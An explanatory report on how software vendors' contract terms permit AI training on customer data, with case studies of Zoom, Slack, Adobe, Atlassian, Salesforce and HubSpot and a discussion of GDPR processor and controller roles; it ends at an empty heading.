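# Disputes over business software terms that let vendors train AI on customer data

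## How can a software vendor gain the right to train AI on a customer's data?

Companies do much of their work in software that other companies run. They hold meetings on Zoom, send messages in Slack, and keep files, designs and sales records on the servers of many smaller vendors. Everything a customer's people put into such software or create in it is customer content. This content is attractive for training AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs better on similar material. The law firm ZwillGen explains in *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) that the easiest data to obtain is whatever already flows through a product, such as customer calls, chat logs and meeting transcripts. Whether a vendor may use it depends largely on the contract. Zoom users in 2023, and Slack and Adobe users in 2024, had disputes with those companies over what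 a few clauses allowed.

For example, a sales representative for a factory equipment maker talks to a buyer at another firm through a meeting service, which records the call and uses a language model to summarize it. Weeks later, a sales manager searches the archive for calls in which a buyer complained about delivery times and finds this one. The vendor of the meeting service may then train a model on the transcript. The vendor's customer is the equipment maker, which pays for the software. The buyer may have no contract with the vendor.

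### The hosting licence and its purposes

Even without AI, the vendor has to copy the recording many times to store it on its servers, back it up and convert it for phones and laptops. It also copies any slides the representative showed. Copyright law generally reserves copying and adaptation to the owner of a work, so the vendor asks for a licence, or permission, to do these things. The usual legal wording sounds alarming, but a right to make "derivative works" may cover only making a thumbnail, and a "sublicensable" right lets the vendor pass its permission on to the firm that runs its servers.

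Dropbox, a file-storage company, had an early dispute of this kind. In *What's yours stays yours* (2011), it conceded that those two terms could sound overly broad and rewrote the clause from scratch. Under the new wording, users gave Dropbox the permissions it needed "solely to provide the Services", with thumbnails, document previews and backups as examples. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) keep that approach, but the list of features now also includes search, text recognition and personalization, and Dropbox may scan files to provide "these and other features".

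"Solely" matters because a licence like this specifies both the acts it permits (copy, modify, display) and the purposes for which the vendor may perform them. Training requires few acts that hosting does not, since the vendor copies transcripts into a dataset and runs software over them. Almost all of the restriction on training therefore comes from the stated purposes, and adding a few words to them can change what the customer has agreed to.

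The most common extra word is "improve". Many customers long ago let vendors use their data to "provide, maintain, support, and improve" the service, and took this to mean debugging, security monitoring and performance tuning. According to National Law Review's *From "Service Improvement" to AI Exploitation* (2026), the same phrase may now be read as permission to train AI systems or build new features from patterns in customer data. The law firm Venable agrees in *Contracting for AI Model Training* that "improve", "build" or "enhance" can authorise training. These are lawyers' warnings, not court rulings. A customer could argue that "improve" meant something narrower when it signed, but it would have to do so after the fact, about a contract that never mentioned training.

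Other vendors ask explicitly for the right to train on customer data. Common Paper, which publishes free standard contracts, includes a separate machine learning clause in its *Cloud Service Agreement*. Section 1.5 limits the provider to using customer content "only as needed to provide and maintain the Product and related offerings", but Section 1.6 authorises the provider to train models on that content. Common Paper explains in *Remove AI training* that the committee behind the contract wanted to help companies offer new features. The page also tells parties how to delete the clause.

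A term saying that customers own their content does little to settle whether the vendor can train AI on it. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models* that a company can keep ownership of its raw data while the vendor builds models that indefinitely retain what they learned from it. The equipment maker would still own its recording but would have no obvious claim on the model.

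### Kinds of data, models and use

The vendor also holds usage data, which is its own record of how people use the software and is separate from customer content. For this call, it includes the length (43 minutes), the two times the audio dropped, and the fact that the representative pressed the summary button. Vendors usually claim much wider rights over usage data than over customer content. Under section 1.4 of Common Paper's contract, the provider may use it freely to improve and promote its products, as long as any data it discloses to others is aggregated and identifies nobody.

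If a customer who objects to training only deletes section 1.6, section 1.4 still applies, and the provider can argue that improving its products with usage data includes training on that data. Common Paper's *Prohibit AI training* has firmer wording that bars the provider from training on customer content or usage data.

If the vendor trains on the transcript, the risk of a leak depends largely on who else will use the resulting model. A shared model learns from many customers' data and serves all of them, so it might reproduce parts of that data, such as the discount offered on the call, in text written for a rival equipment maker. A vendor can instead train a separate copy for one customer. That mostly removes the risk of leaks to other customers, but the customer may miss out on improvements to the shared model, and Venable notes that the private version may cost more.

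The risk also depends on the type of model. A generative model produces text, images or other content, such as the call summary. A predictive model ranks, scores or classifies. It might rank calls in the manager's search results or estimate how likely the buyer is to sign. Because its output is an order or a number, it is far less likely to repeat a sentence from the call. Vendors have long used predictive models, and some of the confusion in the disputes came from readers who took "machine learning" to mean a chatbot.

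Some uses of AI on customer content don't involve training. When the manager asks an assistant what buyers have been saying about delivery times, the software can use retrieval, which means it looks up the relevant transcripts and passes them to the model along with the question. The model uses the transcripts to compose its answer, but its internal numbers don't change. If the customer deletes a transcript, later searches will not find it. If the model has been trained on the transcript, however, deleting it does not undo the changes to the model. The vendor would have to retrain the model or find some way to remove what it had learned.

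A vendor can therefore offer every feature in the example, including the summary and the search, with a model that never trains on this customer's calls. As Venable observes, however, such a model does not improve with use. Training on the calls goes beyond what the customer's own features strictly need, so a vendor that wants to do it has to justify the request by the better product that training might bring.

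### Who agrees, and who can change the terms

Most customers click to accept the vendor's standard contract, called the online terms. According to Business Law Today's *SaaS Agreements* (2021), many cloud providers insist on their own template and refuse to negotiate it, arguing that low margins and shared services make this the industry norm. Larger customers can often negotiate a separate agreement, which normally overrides the online terms.

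The important difference for training is whether the vendor alone can change the contract later. Dropbox may revise its terms to reflect new law or improvements to its services. If a change affects users' rights, Dropbox gives at least 30 days' notice, and anyone who keeps using the service after that has accepted the change. The next version of the terms takes effect on January 1, 2027. Paid teams also have an additional agreement with Dropbox. Under Common Paper's contract, by contrast, both parties must sign or electronically accept any change.

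A vendor can sometimes change the terms while a signed contract is in force, because negotiated agreements often link to web pages that the vendor controls and can rewrite, such as a privacy policy or product-specific terms. National Law Review recommends an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents and puts anything online below the signed agreement.

The US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using consumers' data for AI training and discloses this only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive practice* (2024). The warning concerned consumers, so a business customer cannot be sure of the same protection.

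Some contracts let the vendor train on a customer's data unless the customer opts out, while others allow it only if the customer opts in. Many customers never look at the setting, so whether training happens often depends on the default.

"The customer" in these sentences usually means an administrator. The sales representative on the call may never see the choice, and the guest has even less say. The host switches on an AI notetaker, and participants may or may not see a notice, according to *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. On some systems only the host can manage the tool's settings. Vendors tend to leave it to the customer to get the guest's permission. Under section 6.2 of Common Paper's contract, the customer warrants that it has all the rights needed to submit the content and allow the uses in the agreement. Those uses include training if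 section 1.6 is left in the contract.

Otter.ai, a transcription company, took a similar position when people sued it over recordings they said they had not agreed to. A representative told Gizmodo that users are responsible for obtaining any necessary permissions (*Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*). The plaintiffs also allege that Otter trains its models on the recordings without adequate disclosure. In August 2026 a federal court in California let several of their main claims go ahead, including claims under state and federal wiretapping law, according to the law firm Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*. The court has not decided whether Otter did anything wrong, but the ruling suggests that a vendor's contract with a meeting's host may not protect it from claims by other participants.

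### Processor and controller

If a call contains personal data (information about identifiable people), the contract alone does not settle whether the vendor may train on it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between controllers and processors. A controller decides the "why" and "how" of using personal data, as the French regulator CNIL puts it in *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. When the vendor records and summarises the sales call, the equipment maker is normally the controller and the vendor its processor.

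Training can change the vendor's role. *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), by the law firm Fylgia, summarises a June 2026 report by the Swedish regulator IMY on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. According to the report, a vendor that fine-tunes a model for one customer, on that customer's instructions and for that customer's purposes, will generally remain a processor, but a vendor that does so on its own initiative, to improve a product it can offer to others, looks like a controller. If vendor and customer decide the purposes and essential means together, they may be joint controllers. One vendor can hold different roles for different uses of the same call.

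A controller needs its own lawful basis for processing personal data, so a vendor that trains a shared model on the call must be able to justify the training to regulators itself. The vendor is still a controller if the model is predictive. CNIL treats a streaming platform that reuses customer data to train a recommendation system as a controller, just as it does a company that trains a large language model for a chatbot.

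Careful contract drafting can help a vendor avoid these problems, but only to a degree. In *Can processors use data to train AI, improve products*, Helena Engfeldt and Jonathan Tam, partners at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advise vendors to document the customer's instructions and not to ask for licences, because a request to use data for the vendor's own purposes undermines its status as a processor. In their view, a processor may anonymise personal data and build products with the result, provided the customer instructs it to anonymise the data and benefits from this. However, the ICO, the UK regulator, does not treat the contract as necessarily decisive. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* looks to who has "genuine, real-life influence and control". A regulator seems likely to see an "instruction" to train a shared model as the vendor's own decision if every customer gives it by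 accepting the same online terms.

A customer can also explicitly approve reuse. Under CNIL's 2022 guidance, which Pinsent Masons reported, a cloud provider's reuse of data to improve its services could be compatible with the original purpose, with appropriate safeguards. The customer has to assess the particular reuse and approve it in writing, and cannot give a general authorisation in advance. A broad "improve our services" clause in online terms is hard to reconcile with these requirements.

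American law is looser on this point. California's privacy statute expressly lets a service provider, its rough equivalent of a processor, use personal information to build or improve the services it provides to the business, as Engfeldt and Tam explain. It is less clear how far this permission covers a model that serves other businesses. In wiretapping cases, some California courts treat a vendor on a call as a possible eavesdropper if it is capable of using the data for its own purposes. Holland & Knight (2026) describe one court's application of this test to Invoca, a call-analysis company. Under this test, a broad right to train on customer data might count against a vendor even if it has never used that right.

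These rules protect people, but much of what a company wants to keep secret isn't personal information. A price list or product plan mentioned on the call, for example, may contain no personal data. The customer has to rely mainly on the contract and trade-secret law to protect that material.

### Four questions for any clause

Readers can compare these clauses on four points: which data they cover, which model they cover, what the default is, and who can change it. Common Paper offers two versions of its training terms, the standard section 1.6 and an AI Addendum that replaces it, and they differ considerably on these points.

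| Question | Section 1.6 | AI Addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Which data may the vendor train on? | Customer content and usage data, after aggregation and reasonable efforts at de-identification (removing details that point to a person or company) | Only the categories the parties tick, such as usage data, prompts, outputs or customer content |
| Which model may it train? | Any model in the provider's products, including third-party components | Models in the AI services, with an option to train "solely for Customer's benefit" |
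| What is the default? | Training, unless the parties delete the clause | No training, unless the parties tick a box |
| Who can change it? | Both parties together | Both parties together |

A customer that leaves under the standard terms can ask the provider to delete its content within 60 days, but section 1.6 remains in force after the contract ends.

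## What did the terms of Zoom, Slack and Adobe say, and what did each company change?

### Zoom, August 2023

Section 10 of Zoom's online terms allowed the company to train AI. FunnyMonkey, a privacy blog, traced the wording to a revision of March 31, 2023. The change drew little attention for four months.

Section 10.2 of Zoom's terms covered usage data, which Zoom calls Service Generated Data. Customers consented to Zoom using it "for any purpose" the law permits, including "training and tuning of algorithms and models", as quoted by Dataconomy. Section 10.4, which is reprinted in full by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, covered customer content. It gave Zoom a "perpetual" and "transferable" licence to perform more than twenty acts, from storing content to publishing it. Zoom could do these things to provide the service, as in any hosting licence, but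 also for marketing, "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" and improving its other products, among other purposes. The clause did not require Zoom to ask customers first.

On August 6, the technology site Stack Diary reported that Zoom could now train AI on customer content with no opt-out. In the passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *Zoom's Machine Learning Backlash*, Stack Diary's Alex Ivanovs based this conclusion on a clause about training on usage data, which did not cover customer content. His conclusion was still correct, because section 10.4 covered customer content and named AI as a purpose.

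The reaction was angry, and the news outlet Bellingcat said it would stop using Zoom for calls. But Jesse Woo, a former privacy lawyer, told Sankin, his colleague at the news site The Markup, that such licences were fairly standard and that Zoom's looked alarming because it spelled out every right. Webex, a competitor, reserved the right to monitor content as needed to "support or improve" its service, wording that Woo thought could probably cover training too.

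Zoom's chief operating officer, Aparna Bawa, was answering critics on the forum Hacker News by that evening, according to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback on using calls* (2023). Best of AI's *Zoom's updated terms of service permit training AI on user content* summarizes her reply as saying that customers decided whether to turn on generative features and whether to share content for product improvement. ITPro's *Zoom rejects claims AI training policy is mandatory after users vent confusion* reports that she told another critic on LinkedIn that Zoom had meant the new terms to improve transparency.

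The next day Zoom kept the licence but added a sentence below it promising not to train its models on "audio, video or chat Customer Content" without "your consent". Chief product officer Smita Hashim explained in a blog post that Zoom wanted machine learning rights for uses such as its automatic scanning of webinar invitations for spam and fraud.

Zoom's new sentence did not mention shared screens, attachments or whiteboards, and it restricted only Zoom's own models. It also did not define consent. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told The Record that consent can sometimes mean accepting the terms of service, in which case every customer had already consented.

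Even with a real opt-in, "your consent" in Zoom's terms meant the customer's consent, not that of everyone in the meeting. An administrator or host could switch on Zoom's AI meeting summary, and other participants then saw a notice that the account owner might let Zoom use their inputs for "product improvement, including model training". Gizmodo found that the notice had two buttons, "Leave Meeting" and "Got it". An employee can't easily leave a meeting called by a manager. ISACA pointed to medical appointments, where the healthcare provider would give consent instead of the patient. It also accused Zoom of confusing two decisions, since a customer may want meeting summaries without wanting to supply training data. Zoom told Gizmodo that customers made these choices separately, but this still left both choices to the customer rather than the other participants.

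Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, then blamed the March change on an internal "process failure". In the statement reproduced in WSU's *Zoom Terms of Service Explained* (2023), he said that several customers had opted in to sharing content but that Zoom had not trained on any of it, and he promised that it never would.

Zoom updated its terms on August 11. In the edited version of Hashim's post, Zoom (2023) dropped the consent condition and said it did not use customers' communications to train AI models at all. The promise now covered screen sharing, attachments, poll results, whiteboards and reactions, and it applied to third parties' models as well as Zoom's own.

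Zoom's revised terms still gave it all "rights, title, and interest" in telemetry, product usage and diagnostic data, according to *Dark Reading*, quoted in the blog post *Zoom ToS Allowed Training AI on User Content With No Opt Out* (2023). Woo observed that Zoom could still change the new restrictions later.

Some of Zoom's most sensitive customers were never subject to these clauses. The online terms typically covered people who signed up online, while organizations that bought directly from Zoom had separate contracts. Boise State University told staff and students in *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* that its own agreement overrode the new terms.

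### Slack, May 2024

The Slack dispute began with the company's privacy principles page. TidBITS's *Slack AI Privacy Principles Generate Confusion and Consternation* traced the page back to October 2020, when it did not mention artificial intelligence. Slack later added the term, and by spring 2024 the page had said for more than six months that "to develop AI/ML models, our systems analyze Customer Data", giving messages and files as examples of that data. That wording did not distinguish predictive models from generative ones.

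In mid-May Corey Quinn, an executive at the consulting firm Duckbill Group, posted a screenshot of the page's opt-out instructions on X and asked, with an expletive, what Slack was doing with users' direct messages and files. To opt out, a workspace owner had to email Slack's feedback address with a specific subject line and wait for a reply. Until then, Slack used the workspace's data to help train its shared models, which it calls "global models". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Slack trains AI models on user data*, a newsletter for journalists, also criticized this default.

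Slack replied that the models in question handled channel recommendations, emoji suggestions and search results, and that it did not build them in a way that could reproduce customer data. The page had already included the second assurance. Slack AI, a separate paid add-on with generative features, used other companies' language models and relied on retrieval rather than training on customers' messages. In an engineering post about building Slack AI, Slack said it had considered training a generative model on customer data but could not guarantee strongly enough that the data would stay within each workspace.

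On May 17, Slack reworded the page to say, "We do not develop LLMs or other generative models using customer data", and limited the sentence about analyzing data to "non-generative AI/ML models". The Stack's *Slack privacy furore* (2024) shows the old and new sentences side by side.

Slack kept the default and the email procedure. In a blog post the same day, it argued that its protections were strong enough to justify including everyone. It said that a workspace that opted out would lose no features, but that the shared models would probably work slightly worse there and would tend to get worse for everyone if many customers opted out. The Stack checked the privacy policy, customer terms and security documents that the principles page cited, and found no mention of machine learning or generative AI. The new promise therefore appeared only on the principles page, which Slack had just edited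 within a day.

### How search ranking can learn without learning the text

Slack's assurance depends on its claim that it can train a model on how people use their messages without the model learning the messages' content. Readers can check this claim against an older Slack engineering post on its search ranking.

Suppose someone searches for "roadmap" and gets three messages, M1, M2 and M3, in that order. The software describes each message with a few numbers. The three measures used here come from Slack's post, but their values are invented.

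| Message | Age in days | Match with the query | How often the searcher reads this author | Clicked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| M2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| M3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |

The searcher skipped M1 and clicked M2, so M2 was presumably better in some way. Slack subtracts M1's numbers from M2's to get (+3, −0.1, +0.6), which it labels positive. It labels the reverse, (−3, +0.1, −0.6), negative. It then does the same with M2 and M3. Training adjusts the weight of each measure to make clicked messages score higher than their neighbours. Weights of −0.05 for age, 1 for the match and 1 for familiarity with the author would work here. They give M1 a score of 0.90, M2 1.25 and M3 0.55, so M2 would come first next time.

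One search isn't enough to set the weights. M2 is the oldest of the three messages, so the result could equally reflect a preference for old messages. Ruling that out takes many more searches, which is one reason a vendor wants data from many customers. Slack also had to correct for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top, since they were on average 30% more likely to click a message than the one below it. The new ranking raised the share of searches that led to a click by 9%.

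The model stores only the list of weights. That list doesn't contain the word "roadmap" or any sentence from M2, and a rival company using the same weights could not recover either. Many customers worried that their messages would turn up somewhere else. On that risk, Slack's explanation is sound for this kind of model.

But software has to process the text of the messages to produce the numbers. Slack calculates the match score by comparing the words of the query with those of each message, and its post also lists word count, line breaks and formatting among the useful signals. Slack may have changed these measures since, but its reworded *Privacy Principles* still mentioned counting the words that a query and a message have in common. For emoji suggestions, Slack said it might use an outside model to classify a message's sentiment.

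So the word "analyze" was accurate. Slack's blog post was less precise when it said that its traditional models "do not access message content", which is true of the ranking model but not of the whole system around it. Because the ranking model receives only numbers, the design could partly reassure customers who feared leaks. Customers who objected to Slack processing private messages to improve its own product still had grounds for complaint, and they still had to email Slack to opt out.

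### Adobe, June 2024

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other creative software, had changed its terms in February 2024 without much notice. Section 2.2, which VentureBeat reprints, now said that Adobe might "access, view, or listen to" customers' content in limited ways, by "both automated and manual methods". It also said that automated systems might analyze content "using techniques such as machine learning" to improve Adobe's products.

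In early June Adobe sent users a pop-up asking them to accept the terms again. It mentioned the automated and manual access but did not explain its purpose. Anyone who closed the window could not continue using the software. According to Computing's *Adobe users revolt over updated terms of use*, this locked people out of applications they had already paid for. The blog post *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* (2024) recounts a complaint from the concept artist Sam Santala that users had to accept the terms before they could contact support about them or uninstall the applications.

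Users had two main fears. Designers and film-makers often work on unreleased products under confidentiality agreements, and letting Adobe's staff view their files seemed to breach those agreements. Many users also suspected that Adobe wanted to train Firefly, its image generator, on their work. Section 2.2 did not mention generative AI, but the terms "machine learning" and "improve" were broad enough to include it.

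Adobe first replied that the policy had been in place for many years and that the company had only added clarifying examples. On June 6 it published a fuller explanation. Thacker (2024), in *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash*, reports that the February change was about moderation, including more human review of submitted content. Adobe also said that it did not train Firefly on customer content or claim to own customers' work.

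This answered the question about Firefly but not the one about other models. A critic quoted in *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* wanted Adobe to state in the terms themselves that it did not train any models on customer content. Adobe could not truthfully have said this without changing its practices. In a December 2023 help page, Adobe (2023) had explained that it combined customers' content and used the result to "train our algorithms". This practice, which Adobe called content analysis, applied to files on its servers but not to those on users' own machines, and people with personal accounts could turn it off.

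PetaPixel's *Adobe Revising Terms of Use to Clarify Content Licensing, AI, and Privacy* (2024) reports that on June 10 two executives, Scott Belsky and Dana Rao, promised new terms within about a week. Adobe published them on June 18. In section 2.2(F), Adobe (2024) committed not to use customers' local or cloud content "to train generative AI models", except for content they submit to Adobe Stock, its image marketplace. A separate contributor agreement covers those submissions. Under the new terms, Adobe also would not scan or review files stored on a user's own device, and would limit human review of cloud files to cases such as support requests and reports of abuse.

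Adobe also tightened the hosting licence in section 4.3, stating that it would not use these rights to train generative models or let anyone else do so, unless a customer asked for a custom model. PetaPixel's *Adobe's Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024) remarks that a list of things a company will not do is unusual in a binding contract. Adobe also put non-binding, plain-language summaries beside many sections.

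After Adobe rewrote its terms, content analysis was still on by default for cloud files. Users could opt out except when they used beta software or joined a voluntary improvement programme. Company and school accounts worked differently. Evergreen State College's *Adobe AI Model Training and Content Analysis* told users that Adobe had automatically opted their college accounts out. An employee who signed in with a personal account might therefore have had less protection than a colleague using a company account.

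Belsky told PetaPixel that people had been "justifiably concerned", but said the worst fears about Firefly were unfounded. Most of the several hundred replies to Adobe's announcement of the new terms were still negative, according to Thacker, and some came from users who didn't believe the company.

### What the companies could do and what they did

| | Zoom | Slack | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the disputed text permitted | AI training on customer content and usage data | "AI/ML models" developed from both, unless the customer opted out, but none able to reproduce customer data | Machine learning on customer content to improve products |
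| What the company said it did | Trained no AI models on communications content, though some customers had opted in | Trained predictive models on numbers derived from messages and their use | Trained algorithms on combined cloud content, but not Firefly |
| What the revision ruled out | Training any AI model on communications content | Training generative models on customer data | Training generative models on customer content outside Adobe Stock |
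| What remained | Broad rights over usage data | Predictive models, with an opt-out by email | Content analysis, with an opt-out |

Zoom's terms had the broadest clause, but the company ended up making the strictest promise. Slack and Adobe were actually training models on data from or about customer content, so they ruled out only generative models and continued their other training.

The critics relied mostly on the wording of the terms, and none of those quoted here produced evidence that any of the three companies had trained a generative model on ordinary customer content. Adobe did train Firefly on images that contributors had uploaded to Adobe Stock. Contributors could not opt out, though Adobe paid them a bonus, and VentureBeat notes that Adobe defended the practice by saying the marketplace's terms allowed it. Those contributors had offered their images for sale, unlike a designer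 who saves a client's file to the cloud.

The absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders could not inspect the companies' training data. Slack's published design at least fits its account. Zoom is the hardest case to judge, because its consent screen mentioned model training and several customers had agreed to share their content. Yuan's word is the only evidence that Zoom never used this content.

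## What do vendors promise now, and have the promises held?

Of Zoom, Slack and Adobe, only Zoom responded to its dispute by promising not to train any AI on customers' communications. In 2026, Slack still trained predictive models on customer data unless customers opted out. At least one other vendor has since withdrawn a promise about AI training.

### Personal and business accounts

The companies that build the leading AI models make their firmest promises to business customers. Semjonova reports in *Salesforce's New AI Data Setting Sparks Debate Over What Customers Agreed To* that most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have moved towards an explicit opt-in for training on business data. By contrast, OpenAI may train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switches this off, and Anthropic adopted a similar opt-out for personal Claude accounts in 2025.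 GitHub, which hosts software code, makes the same distinction for its coding assistant, Copilot. It trains by default on interactions from individual plans, but its contracts protect Business and Enterprise customers.

As with Adobe, protection therefore depends on which account is used. If the equipment maker's sales representative pastes a call transcript into a personal chatbot account, the company's agreement with the chatbot's maker does not protect the transcript.

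### Atlassian's change of August 2026

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track their work, and Confluence, where they write shared pages. Its AI assistant, Rovo, works across both. Roughly 300,000 organisations use Atlassian's cloud software, according to *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* (Carey, 2026).

Atlassian used to rule out some training by contract. In AI terms that took effect in October 2025, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use inputs or outputs to "train or improve the AI Offerings across customers". Inputs are whatever a customer gives an AI feature, such as a question to Rovo, and outputs are what the feature returns. Atlassian stated this more broadly in the title of a support page, "Rovo and Atlassian Intelligence customer data is not used for AI model training".

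In April 2026 the company announced that from August 17 it would use customers' data to improve its products for everyone. Until then, it had used this data only to improve the service for the customer it came from. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* divide the data into two kinds:

- "In-app data" is customer content, such as the text of Confluence pages and the comments on Jira tasks.
- Metadata includes numbers derived from that content, such as a page's complexity score. It also includes phrases that many customers use in searches and Rovo chats, such as "vacation policy".

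The customer's plan determines the defaults and which of them an administrator can change, as Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* set out:

| Plan | Customer content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, but can be switched off | Always on |
| Premium | Off, but can be switched on | Always on |
| Enterprise | Off, but can be switched on | On, but can be switched off |

Atlassian customers on every plan can switch off the use of their content for AI training, but only the top-paying ones can opt out of the use of their metadata. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* missed this distinction and reported that only top-paying users could opt out. *We need to talk about data protection*, by the Atlassian partner honicon, described the settings correctly but still objected to them, arguing that a company that takes trust seriously would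 protect all customers equally, whatever they pay.

Atlassian departed most clearly from its old promise in its handling of metadata, though metadata sounds like the less sensitive half. Under the 2025 terms, a question typed into Rovo was an input, so Atlassian could not use it to improve AI for other customers. Atlassian may now extract common phrases from those questions and from Rovo's answers, and customers on three of the four plans cannot refuse. It lists training its search models as one use of these phrases. According to Atlassian's *How Rovo customer data is handled*, it may also use metadata to fine-tune open-source models on its own infrastructure. This is the same support page under a new title. Atlassian changed the text before the title, so for a while its explanation of how it might train models appeared on a page headed "not used for AI model training".

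Atlassian did keep its promise about outside AI companies, which still may not train on its customers' data.

Atlassian's safeguards probably protect people better than they protect trade secrets. The company removes names and email addresses and combines data before using it. From its data on common phrases, it also drops anything rare, so the codename of an unreleased product should not get through, although the FAQs give no figure for how many customers must use a phrase before it counts as common. Page text is harder to make safe. Removing every name from a pricing plan, for example, leaves the plan's contents intact, and its owner has to trust that Atlassian's aggregation hides whose it was.

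### A small firm and a bank

Suppose a design studio is on Atlassian's Standard plan. Unless someone has changed the settings, Atlassian may use the text of the studio's pages and tasks. An administrator can switch this off for the whole studio or exclude only certain spaces, such as the one for a client's secret product. Atlassian starts using a new space as soon as someone creates it, so an administrator who excludes spaces individually has to watch for new ones. With a new app, the studio would have 30 days to adjust the settings before Atlassian starts using the app's data.

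On its current plan, the studio can withhold its content for free but can't withhold its metadata. Upgrading to Premium would change the default for content, but only Enterprise would let the studio withhold both.

A bank on Enterprise, Atlassian's most expensive plan, shares metadata but not content by default. Atlassian excludes "certain" financial services customers altogether, so the bank may not need to do anything, but it would need to check whether it is one of them. It would also need to check its subsidiaries, because settings apply separately to each organisation registered with Atlassian. A subsidiary with its own Standard account would contribute its pages by default. If the bank moved to a cheaper plan, Atlassian would switch metadata sharing on after 30 days' notice.

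Government bodies are also excluded, as are organisations covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Carey also lists customers who manage their own encryption keys. Universities are not excluded, even government-run ones. For now Atlassian doesn't use data from apps that lack the new settings, such as Trello and the video tool Loom, or from software that customers run on their own servers. It does use data from some connectors, which bring in material from other software.

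### What an opt-out removes

Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* promises that when a customer switches a setting off, Atlassian will remove the customer's content from its training datasets within 30 days and the derived numbers within 90 days. Atlassian also promises to retrain any models trained on that data.

Atlassian gives no deadline for the retraining. Carey reports a 90-day deadline, but in Atlassian's own text that period applies to removing the derived numbers. A model could therefore stay in use for some time after the data behind it has been removed. Common phrases are another exception. Atlassian may keep, for up to seven years, data that it no longer associates with any one customer, so a customer that opts out stops adding phrases but can't withdraw the old ones.

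The change went ahead on schedule. Atlassian now says in its FAQs that the new terms "went into effect on August 17, 2026".

### Salesforce and a right that customers had overlooked

Salesforce, which owns Slack and sells software for managing sales and customer records, faced a dispute in 2026 even though it had not changed what it was allowed to do with customer data. Its spring release added a switch that administrators could turn off to stop the company from using their data. The switch was on by default, and Salesforce said in its description that it might use customers' data to train "global predictive AI models", which are shared models that score or rank. Previously, customers had to file a support request to opt out.

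Many customers learned of the practice from the switch. Christopher Hickman, who designs Salesforce systems for businesses, asked whether this wasn't exactly what Salesforce had said it wouldn't do, and whether that assurance wasn't the reason for paying Salesforce in the first place. Others replied that the contract had allowed it all along. "This has been the case for years," wrote Francis Pindar, a consultant, adding that almost nobody reads the main agreement. Andrew Russo, a vice president at the manufacturer BACA Systems, told Semjonova that he could trace the references in his company's agreements back to 2018.

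Pindar and Russo have a good answer to the charge that Salesforce broke its word, but not to the complaint about the default. Customers who had to file a support request to opt out first had to know that Salesforce was collecting their data. The new switch made opting out much easier, and it also seems to have been the first clear notice that many customers saw. Salesforce says that once a customer opts out, it collects no new data and, within 30 days, deletes what it already has. The release notes, as Semjonova describes them, don't cover models that Salesforce has already trained on that data.

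### HubSpot and the pooling of contacts

HubSpot, another seller of sales and marketing software, did reverse a change. On July 1, 2026, it published new terms to prepare for Contact Discovery, a feature for finding sales leads that it planned to launch on August 4. The feature would draw on a shared set of business contacts, built partly from the records of customers who had data enrichment switched on, a setting that fills gaps such as missing job titles. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the data would include names, job titles, employers, work email addresses and signals showing whether an address still worked. HubSpot said it would leave out notes, deals and call recordings. The Information reports that HubSpot told customers by email that it would collect the data by default and might share it with other customers.

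TNW's *HubSpot tried to feed its AI with customer data* compares HubSpot's pooling of customers' contacts with the Zoom and Slack disputes. But for many customers, pooling contacts is worse than training a model on them, because the purpose of a shared list is to give those contacts to other customers. A salesperson at a rival firm could find a buyer whose details another HubSpot customer had spent months collecting, whereas a model trained on a million contacts might never reproduce any of them.

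HubSpot had separate settings for enrichment and AI model training, and customers could not tell how the two interacted. One asked on HubSpot's forum whether contacts would still go into the pool if she turned off model training but left enrichment on. Based on HubSpot's description of the settings, it appears the contacts would.

On July 5, after complaints and threats to switch providers, HubSpot's chief product and technology officer, Duncan Lennox, published a post titled "We Got This Wrong. And We Are Fixing It." He withdrew the July 1 changes and promised that any future enrichment feature built on customer data would be "fully and transparently opt-in".

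Lennox's promise did not cover model training, which HubSpot had been doing for years. In 2024 HubSpot was already telling customers that it used their data to build AI models and that they could opt out by email. HubSpot's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, let the company use customer data to "train our AI models" unless the customer changes a setting. Slack promises to train only predictive models on customer data, but the HubSpot clause has no such limit. If a customer opts out, HubSpot promises only to stop collecting their data for training, whereas Atlassian also promises to retrain its models.

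HubSpot revised its terms again on August 27. ConductAtlas' *HubSpot Terms of Service* (2026), a summary of the new version, reports that model training now has its own subsection and that the opt-out remains. It also reports that a new passage lets HubSpot develop "commercial datasets" from tracking data, which HubSpot's code collects on its customers' websites. Customers can switch off the sharing of some of this data. Using tracking data is different from pooling the contacts in customers' records, so the new passage doesn't necessarily break Lennox's promise, but HubSpot evidently hasn't given up on building shared datasets.

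### What holds a vendor to its word?

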